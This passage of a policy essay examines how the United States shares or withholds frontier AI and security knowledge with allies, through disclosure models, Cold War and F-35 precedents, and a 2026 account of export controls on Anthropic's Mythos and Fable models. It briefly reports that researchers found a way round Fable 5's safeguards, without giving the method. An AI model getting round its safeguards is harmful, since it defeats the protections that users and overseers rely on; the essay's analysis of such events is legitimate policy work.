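Waiting can also change whether the finder gains by telling its ally. Suppose that after 20 days the finder has patched two-thirds of its machines. Its loss from a leak would now be about 333 instead of 1,000, and the chance of a leak in the remaining ten days is about 2 per cent, so the expected loss is less than 7. If the ally's benefit has shrunk in proportion to the days left, it is 30, which the finder counts as 15, so the finder now gains by telling. Even a fairly selfish government should therefore warn its allies before it has finished its own repairs.

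The first adopter should warn its allies of a flaw before it publishes the fix, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. An ally that first hears of a flaw from the published fix may have less time than the attackers.

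A finder that wants to use the flaw for spying has less reason to tell an ally about it. An ally that patches its own copy may alert the software's maker, and the finder would then lose a source of intelligence. Telling the ally also risks a leak.

### Why a friend's gain may matter

In the example the finder undervalues its ally's safety. The relative-gains argument goes further, because it concerns a state that positively dislikes its partner's gaining more than it does. Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its partner, as distinct from what both gain together. In the 1988 article *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

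U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap in the partner's favour. Grieco expected k to be small between friends and large between enemies, but never zero, since a friend may one day become an enemy.

Suppose two allies swap warnings about flaws and, as in the example, a country gains 90 from each warning it receives and loses 60 from each it gives. If each gives five, both gain 150, the gap is zero and k has no effect. Now suppose the country with the better AI gives five warnings and receives four. It gains 360 and loses 300, a net gain of 60, while its ally gains 450 and loses 240, a net gain of 210. The stronger country is still better off than if it had shared nothing, but because its ally gains 150 more, its utility is 60 − 150k. The swap fails once k exceeds 0.4, because that utility is then negative.

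Grieco studied allies as well as rivals. In a later book, he examined the trade rules that the United States and the European Community negotiated in the 1970s, and argued that European governments were wary of some of them because they expected American firms to benefit more.

Critics accept that such fears exist but doubt that they often determine what states do. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that a partner's larger gain matters only if the partner could later use it for coercion, and that the cost of war usually makes this unlikely. Duncan Snidal pointed out the same year that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses a deal with one partner may fall behind others that make deals.

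Both objections apply to AI. No NATO member plans to fight the United States, so Powell's argument suggests that Washington should worry little about allied gains in security. Commercial gains are different, since an allied company could use the same knowledge to take American customers without any threat of force. Snidal's point applies to withholding because an ally that Washington refuses can turn to an open-weight model about three months behind, and the benefit then goes to that model's developer, which is usually Chinese. Relative gains therefore help explain reluctance to share model-building methods more than reluctance to warn an ally about a flaw.

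### When secrecy makes a race safer

Governments might also keep their capabilities secret for fear of provoking a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful but dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. Each state has a randomly drawn research capability, x, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows research one for one, so a state's performance in the race is x − s.

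The state that performs better is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. State 1 wins with probability e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) / (e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) + e^(m(x₂ − s₂))). If state 1 leads by 0.2 in performance, its chance of winning is about 55 per cent when m is 1 and about 88 per cent when m is 10. A state therefore gains more by cutting corners when decisiveness is higher.

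The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster in both countries. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter η measures enmity and ranges from just above 0 to 1. When η is 1, a state values a rival's safe win no more than a disaster, and when η is near 0, it values that win almost as much as its own.

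Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three information settings. If neither state knows its own capability, both choose the same level of safety. If each knows only its own, strong states choose more safety because they expect to win anyway, while weak states take more risk in the hope of winning. The danger comes from weak states that win by luck. This second setting is never safer than the first.

If capabilities are public, everything depends on the gap. In the extreme case in which the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that figure:

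| Gap in capability | Chance of disaster, high enmity (η = 0.9) | Chance of disaster, low enmity (η = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

Disclosure lowers the risk when it reveals a wide gap between the two states, because the laggard stops trying and the leader can take more care, but it raises the risk when it reveals a narrow one. Whether it raises or lowers the risk on average, across all possible gaps, depends on decisiveness (m). In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own choice.

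Proof of a rival's capabilities may prevent a race or speed one up, and the Cold War offers examples of both. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production without proving it. The United States believed it was behind and hurried to build missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Proof of the true figures might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 was a public demonstration by a close competitor, and it drove the Americans to speed up a satellite programme that Eisenhower had not hurried.

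The model fits allies only in part. Enmity between them is low, and Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But η also reflects the size of the prize, so two friendly countries that both expect AI to decide which of them dominates the world economy could behave like moderate enemies. The table also shows that near-equals run a high risk even when enmity is low.

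In practice few allies are near-equals. The gap between the United States and any allied developer is wide and already public, which is the safest case in the model, so Washington can't justify hiding its AI test results from Britain or France on the grounds that sharing them might provoke a race. It could still fear that the results would reach China, a close competitor, and change how China behaves. The model can't represent this because it has only two players. It also treats what each side knows as fixed, whereas real governments choose what to disclose.

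One of its assumptions, that a disaster hurts everyone, does hold between allies. A government that keeps its safety methods from an ally leaves itself exposed to the ally's accidents with dangerous systems, which do as much damage as an enemy's.

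## What happened with earlier technologies?

The United States withheld technology from its allies long before frontier AI models existed. Enough time has passed since the disputes over nuclear weapons, satellite navigation, exports to the Soviet bloc and the F-35 fighter to compare what the United States feared, how the ally responded and which side gave way.

### Nuclear weapons

Britain at first led the work on an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an efficient bomb, and by September 1941 Churchill's government had decided to build one. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British then showed no enthusiasm for President Roosevelt's proposal of a joint project. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell,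 had warned that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the world, and that he would not put himself at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. Within a year the American Manhattan Project was ahead, Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to share. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 the two countries pooled their work, promised to tell no third party and gave each other a veto over using the bomb. In 1944 Roosevelt also agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after the war, but he never told his own government, and the promise lapsed when he died.

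The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* cut Britain off from American atomic data, both civilian and military. Anyone who passed on such data risked a death sentence. The act's stated policy was to share even industrial knowledge only when there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use. Congress made the bill stricter for fear of leaks. After the public learned in February 1946 of a Soviet spy network in Canada, a section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Some Americans also wanted secrecy to keep their country's lead, because they believed that only the United States had the secret of the bomb.

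Britain secretly began its weapons programme in January 1947, at a meeting that excluded the main economic ministers. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development." A year later, in a limited deal with the United States, Britain gave up its wartime veto and some of its uranium in return for technical information. In February 1950 Klaus Fuchs, by then a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed to spying. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, wrote that talks between the two countries went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time". In 1951 the US Congress allowed some exchange on reactors and nuclear materials, but still none on weapon design.

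Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, so Britain had to start again on a hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in 1957. The two countries settled the dispute when Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958 and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

Britain legally qualified for that agreement because of its own success in developing atomic weapons. Under the 1958 amendment, the president may exchange weapons data only with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain was the only ally that met this condition. It also had technical knowledge to trade. At one of the first technical meetings, American delegates called a recess after a British scientist described designs more advanced than they had expected.

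But Britain had been a nuclear power for five years when Washington changed its mind about sharing, and the timing owed more to the Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik in October 1957. Less than three weeks later, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told President Eisenhower that American alliances were approaching a "somewhat precarious state", because allies relied on nuclear weapons but had little say over them. The two men agreed to ask for a change in the law. Personal loyalty mattered too. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower saying in August 1958 that the exchange with Britain should be "full and generous". He recalled Britain's wartime help with intelligence, radar and jet engines, while the Atomic Energy Commission had favoured a "measured" approach.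 France tested a bomb in 1960 and got no comparable agreement. An ally therefore needed its own bomb to get full sharing, but having one did not guarantee it.

Sharing also remained conditional after 1958. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a 1987 British defence memo, which concluded that the exchange was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility". According to the memo, the United States "withdrew support from all but basic technology matters" between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had halted its nuclear tests.

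### Satellite navigation

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and let civilians use it free of charge. Until May 2000 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, saying this would keep enemies from using it to guide weapons. The errors left civilian receivers accurate to only about 100 metres. Allied armed forces could obtain the accurate, encrypted signal, but allied airlines, surveyors and shipping companies could not. Europeans also feared that the United States might deny them the signal altogether in a crisis.

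Europe responded with Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, which European governments approved in 1999. SpaceWar's *European Satellite Project Over Budget 13 Years Late* describes Galileo's purposes as independence and civilian control, although its receivers can also use GPS. The Pentagon objected that Galileo's planned signals could interfere with the military GPS signal, and the two sides settled the dispute in 2004 by agreeing on compatible signals.

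ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports the French Court of Auditors' estimate that Galileo and EGNOS, a smaller system that corrects GPS signals over Europe, would cost the EU more than $14 billion between 1994 and 2020, including $11 billion for Galileo alone. The original budget was $5 billion. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) blamed inadequate management, and the auditors also criticised member states for holding up decisions in order to protect their own industries.

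Galileo began service in December 2016, more than 16 years after President Clinton had switched off the errors in GPS, which removed Europe's original complaint. The new system insured Europe against being denied GPS, which never happened. It also let Europe withhold a signal from others. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the other members decided to exclude it from Galileo's encrypted government service, which Britain had helped to pay for. Britain planned a replacement and abandoned it in 2020.

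### Exports to the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also withheld technology together. Through the Coordinating Committee (COCOM), which met in Paris, they agreed which militarily useful goods their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc. The stated reason, in a Reagan administration text from September 1987, was to protect the "qualitative technology edge" of Western and Japanese weapons (Reagan Library, 1987). Each of the 16 members enforced the rules on its own companies.

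A Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, broke them. In April 1981 it contracted to supply the Soviet Union with four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape submarine propellers 30 feet across. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* explains that Japan's trade ministry was given paperwork describing a simpler, permitted model and a civilian customer. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years.

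The affair became public in 1987. Norway admitted its violations early that year, and Japan followed by July after what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* calls months of foot-dragging. American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer for the cameras, and the Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products for up to five years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported. The final law of 1988 was milder, barring imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barring their parent companies from selling to the US government. A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives. Japan and Norway also tightened their export controls and penalties. According to the CIA, Washington regarded these changes as the best protection against a repeat. COCOM closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved.

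The damage from the sale is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials had contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after it. The case supports Lin-Greenberg's point that rivals look for the weakest member of a group. It also adds a motive that a government would not catch by vetting its own officials, because the sellers were private companies that wanted the business.

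### The F-35

Britain chose the F-35, then called the Joint Strike Fighter, in 2001 and planned to buy up to 150. It was the largest foreign investor in the programme, but the United States withheld the aircraft's source code and other technology, saying it had to protect sensitive designs. In March 2006 the procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told Congress that Britain would not sign up to production without "operational sovereignty". The defence ministry's definition, given in The Engineer's *Sovereignty assured*, covers control over essentials such as operating, maintaining and repairing the aircraft. Australia made a similar threat, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*, and British MPs asked for a "plan B" in case Britain had to withdraw.

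President Bush and Prime Minister Blair then agreed on principles for sharing. FlightGlobal noted that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, would probably still need an American export licence for each transfer, though an accord between the governments should guarantee approval. Drayson signed in December 2006, saying he had received "the necessary assurances" (*Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal*, 2006). Three years later the Pentagon said it would keep the source code to itself, and Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes* reported that Britain still expected to get the data it needed. In the end Britain could fly and maintain the aircraft, and prepare its mission data at a laboratory on an American air base in Florida, but it did not have the source code.

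Turkey, also a partner in the programme, lost the aircraft entirely. On 17 July 2019 the White House announced that it was removing Turkey because Turkey had bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. DW's *US removes Turkey from F-35 program* (2019) quotes the White House as saying that the F-35 "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform". The White House also accused Turkey of undermining NATO commitments to move away from Russian systems, so the removal punished Turkey's choice of supplier as well as protecting the F-35's secrets. AIN's *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019) reported that Turkey would not receive the 100 aircraft it had on order.

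Turkey called the claim about the S-400 "baseless". The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the U.S.'s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) complained that Washington had never answered Turkey's proposal for a working group with NATO. Turkish factories made numerous parts for the aircraft, as PBS's *U.S. kicking NATO ally Turkey out of fighter program* (2019) noted, but this did not keep Turkey in the program because Washington could find other suppliers. Turkey turned to its own stealth fighter, Kaan, whose prototype first flew in 2024 with American engines.

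### The cases compared

| Case | What Washington withheld | Stated reason | What the ally did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Atomic data, from 1946 | No safeguards against destructive use | Britain built its own bomb | Sharing resumed in 1958, on conditions |
| GPS | Accurate civilian signal | Enemy use | Europe built Galileo | Errors ended in 2000; Galileo opened in 2016 |
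| COCOM | Sensitive goods, withheld from the Soviet bloc jointly with allies | Western technological edge | Japanese and Norwegian firms sold them anyway | Sanctions and tighter allied controls |
| F-35, Britain | Source code | Protection of sensitive designs | Britain threatened not to sign | Control over use, without the code |
| F-35, Turkey | The aircraft | Russian missiles could expose its secrets | Turkey kept the missiles | Removal; Turkey develops its own fighter |

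Britain did best, and both times it had something Washington wanted, first warhead designs and then a large order and a share of the costs. Even so, it never obtained a supply that the United States could not restrict, whereas Europe did by paying for a whole system and waiting two decades. Fear of leaks appears in every row, but the 1946 law also protected a monopoly, and Washington removed Turkey partly for buying from Russia.

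### Where the comparison with AI holds

People who write about AI like the nuclear comparison because few companies can supply what either technology needs. Supply is more concentrated in AI. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A producer state therefore has at least as much power over who can build a frontier model as it ever had over who could build a bomb.

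An AI model hosted by its developer is more like GPS than like a bomb or a milling machine, because the owner can degrade or deny access from a distance. Bombs and milling machines stay with whoever has them. The F-35 falls in between, since a delivered aircraft keeps flying until it needs parts or new software. Turkey never took its F-35s home, because the first ones were still in the United States for training when Washington expelled it from the program.

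Unlike the earlier technologies, frontier AI models belong to private companies. A government agency controlled the American bomb after 1946, and no company could offer it to Britain. AI companies want foreign customers, which gives allies a lobby in Washington that Britain lacked in 1946. But private ownership also leaves allies with weaker guarantees. Drayson had an agreement between governments, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski note that the allied users who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no contractual remedy. An ally that wants assurances like Britain's would need them from both the company and the company's government.

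Delay also matters more for AI. Britain took almost six years to get from deciding to build an atomic bomb to testing one, and Galileo took more than 17 years from approval to service. Galileo was still worth finishing because a navigation signal designed in the 1990s was still useful in 2016. A frontier model would be badly out of date after a tenth of that time. Galileo's $11 billion, spread over 26 years, comes to about $420 million a year, which would pay for roughly one frontier training run at 2026 prices and less than half of one at the prices Woodward and Rogoyski expect for 2027.

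An ally hoping to repeat Britain's success of 1958 would therefore do better to make "substantial progress" in something Washington needs and lacks than to copy American AI models. The Turkish case suggests that this contribution must also be hard to replace, like ASML's lithography machines, because Washington was able to replace Turkey's aircraft parts.

### When control collapsed

American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s partly because software can be copied. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The American government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so it required licences to export strong encryption, even to most allies. Companies could freely export only weak products, typically with keys 40 binary digits long. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke such a key in three and a half hours with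 a network of about 250 computers.

Stronger encryption programs were already available abroad. Supporters of one, PGP, printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the controls as "increasingly ineffective" from the early 1990s, and the Cato Institute (1999), which opposed them, argued that strong encryption was easily available around the world. In September 1999 the Clinton administration promised to lift most limits on key length, and it issued the new rules in January 2000. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) describe a long struggle between the government and the computer industry, which saw the outcome as a victory.

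The EU pushed Washington further in July 2000 by creating a zone in which most encryption products could move without a licence. Within weeks, the administration announced that it would update its own policy in response, according to EPIC's *Previous Crypto Policy News*. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that by October the administration had simplified exports to 23 countries, including the EU's members. Europe did not need to build a rival system, as it did for satellite navigation with Galileo, because its companies could already make encryption products and would have taken sales from American firms.

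The Cipher Brief describes the reversal as a choice. In its account, the White House decided that secure communications and a strong American industry were worth some loss of intelligence, and the loss turned out to be minimal because encryption was costly and slow and few people used it. This is compatible with the view that the controls collapsed, since a government loses little by giving up a control that is already failing.

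Open-weight models are the part of AI that most resembles encryption software, because anyone can copy them and the best are Chinese, beyond the reach of American licences. But PGP ran on a home computer, while the largest open-weight models need dozens of AI processors, so a government that controls chips can still limit who runs them at scale. The politics also differ, because American software companies largely opposed encryption controls, whereas in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against the companies defending open models.

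American courts could still make open models harder to control. In April 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Other courts upheld the encryption controls, and the rulings generally depended on whether judges saw the code as expression or as a working tool. A developer who challenged a ban on publishing model weights would have a harder case, because people can read ideas in source code but not directly in billions of numbers.

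## Which allies could use frontier AI in 2026?

An ally's access to American frontier AI in 2026 depended on the month, the model and its developer, and hardly at all on the ally's treaty with the United States. Anyone in an allied country could pay to use the models on general sale, except for 18 days in June. American organisations were the first to get the versions with fewer limits on hacking. Britain came closest to regular access to those versions, but lost it for a time in September.

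### The eighteen preferred countries

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. The rule would have let companies send advanced chips almost freely to the 18 countries in the top tier, almost none to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, and a capped amount to everyone else. The top tier included Ireland, New Zealand and Taiwan, which are not in NATO, but left out NATO members such as Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

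The Trump administration announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and said it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the outcome as a policy of not enforcing the rule. For allies, this had the same effect as ending it.

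Governments in the middle tier of the old rule had reason to resent their status, but they knew what it was and could lobby for a better one. After May 2025, Washington had no published list of countries it trusted with frontier AI. When officials decided a year later to restrict a model, they had no existing category between Americans and foreigners. The old rule would not have settled that case by itself, because it covered weights that cross a border, and customers of a hosted model never receive the weights.

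### Anthropic chooses its partners

The company Anthropic imposed the first restriction of 2026 in April, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the mostly American members of Project Glasswing. European governments wanted the model too. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU institutions openly demanded access and that only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first. An evaluation shows a government how dangerous a model is, but it does not let the government's engineers use the model to search their hospitals' software for flaws. Glasswing members were using it for that kind of search.

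The White House supported a head start for American defenders. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Ferren, who used to plan cyber operations at the Pentagon, describes a strategy of repairing as many flaws as possible before adversaries acquired similar models. Ferren thinks the strategy needs to include allies, since American bases in Japan run on local power, water and communications. Patching only systems in the United States would leave American forces abroad exposed.

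Stanciuc reports that the NSA and CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, also tested Mythos for both defence and digital espionage. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA to use it in operations against adversaries. Having the model before others helps with both defence and espionage, but only espionage is a reason to keep withholding it after the vulnerabilities are patched.

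By the summer, Anthropic had announced that Glasswing would add 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic also offered Mythos to the EU.

### The order on testing

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. Chatham House notes that lobbying had reportedly cut the access period from 90 days.

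The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order does not mention allies. The only beneficiaries it gives as examples, besides public bodies, are American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A developer that follows the scheme may still count a foreign institute among its trusted partners, but the institute gets access after the American government. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

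Three days later, a national security memorandum addressed the government's own dependence on AI companies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the memorandum's instruction that no company or adversary should be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Within a week, the government made Anthropic cut off allied users' access to its AI. Later that month, the EU asked Washington for an assurance much like the one in the memorandum.

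### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for an export. The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

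The letter required a licence for foreign access rather than forbidding it outright, so in principle Anthropic could have applied for one on behalf of a Japanese ministry. But the requirement took effect immediately, on a Friday evening, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Harvard Law Review notes that the rules also count any organisation not incorporated in the United States as foreign, so the letter covered allied companies and public bodies as well as individuals.

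Access came back in stages:

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Any customer | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| From 1 July | Any customer | Selected American organisations, with others under discussion |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", all of them American, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. So for a few days a Canadian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but the Canadian government could not.

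The legal basis for the worldwide licence requirement was weak. Commerce cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the models' reported capabilities give a factual basis for concern about those agencies, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on such grounds unprecedented.

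A more basic dispute is whether using a hosted model is an export at all. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that giving customers remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. Commerce's best reply is that access makes distillation possible and so gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters with the older example of compiled programs. Commerce does not treat releasing one to a foreigner in the United States as an export, although a patient engineer can reconstruct some of its source code.

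Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls and wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Allies have a stake in the dispute over whether access to a hosted model is an export. If it is, Washington can cut their citizens off from any model hosted by an American company with one letter. If it isn't, Washington needs a new law or the company's cooperation. Cooperation can be enough. In the weeks after 30 June, no export control kept Mythos 5 from allies, yet only American organisations had it, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on adding others at home and abroad. A foreign ministry can read and contest a regulation, but it has far less to read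 or contest when a company and its government reach an understanding.

### Explaining the June order

Officials explained the order as a precaution against leaks. Lutnick's notice of withdrawal refers to "diversion risks", the danger that the models would end up with the wrong users. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). There was some reason for concern, because outsiders had reportedly gained unauthorised access to restricted models, as Ferren notes.

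Fear of diversion to China explains a restriction on China much better than one that cut off French hospitals and Anthropic's own foreign staff. American customers would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to tell them apart from foreign ones. Anthropic also tested the capability described in the Amazon report and found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce it. Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but if it is correct, the order denied allies a capability that a Chinese company already offered.

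Haste better explains the order's reach. Kessler told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. A normal licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. The State Department therefore did not have to approve a measure that cut off every American ally at once. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the security concern.

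Kessler disputed that the decision was hasty. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and pointed to assessments by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers either did not share the alarm of 12 June or soon stopped sharing it.

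Others suspected that domestic politics was behind the June order. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose" and sought exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the administration on AI, could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery".

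In the same month, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The policy of holding back strong models therefore applied to both companies, though OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order. Bad relations between the government and Anthropic may explain that difference, but they don't explain the policy. Anthropic's own publicity also played a part. It had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and the security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

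Axios treats the affair as leverage, part of a transactional approach in which allies must show how they help the United States win the AI race. Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe should be "very careful". But the bargaining that ended the June order was with Anthropic. Bove (2026) reports that, according to Lutnick, officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the order was withdrawn after Anthropic made several promises, including to detect and address security problems proactively.

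Anthropic has gone further, publicly committing to give American officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication and supply computing power for their research. None of these commitments extends to an allied government. Whatever its purpose, the order gave the American government earlier knowledge of frontier models than it had before, and so a longer lead over its allies.

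It also changed what "voluntary" means in the June executive order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process the order lays out. An American developer has to consider this before giving an ally early access.

### Trusted partners, from the G7 to Ankara

At the G7 summit in France, days after the letter, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models, according to Ferren. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

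Chatham House reports attempts at the summit to negotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. It expects such a scheme to increase fears of a gap between the countries inside it and the rest. Partners outside the G7 had noticed the same danger. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official responsible for technology diplomacy, told Axios it was "very important" that trusted and strategic partners took part, instead of having controls imposed on them. The American exemption a week or so later must have disappointed them, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June used "trusted partners" for a set of American organisations.

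The EU did no better. It lost its offer of Mythos within days, and when it joined Pax Silica in late June, it failed to get a guarantee of access to chips and models. On 1 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU hoped to "intensify" its talks with Anthropic and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Having a second supplier reduced the harm, though the same Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter too. An EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity.

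NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc, drawing on Politico's reporting, wrote beforehand that access to models such as Mythos would be a major concern at the summit but hardly feature in its official business. Trump arrived with unusual leverage because his government decided which allies could use the best hacking models. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that every capability available to adversaries is also available to allies if they move first. That is true of open-weight models and products on general sale, but it was not true of Mythos 5, which an Estonian agency could not obtain however quickly it moved.

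The subject was better suited to private conversations than to formal meetings. The treaty gave the 32 members no common claim to press. Each had its own relationship with Washington and with the companies, and an ally hoping for early access had little to gain from a collective complaint. A. J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that would profit from a turn away from American models, said governments were concluding that they should work with the American ecosystem where possible and "build around what we can't."

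### Britain loses a model and gets it back

Britain had more to lose than other allies because its testing body, AISI, routinely examines American models before their release. AISI had worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, so British testers had already tested the model when the US Commerce Department barred all Britons from using it.

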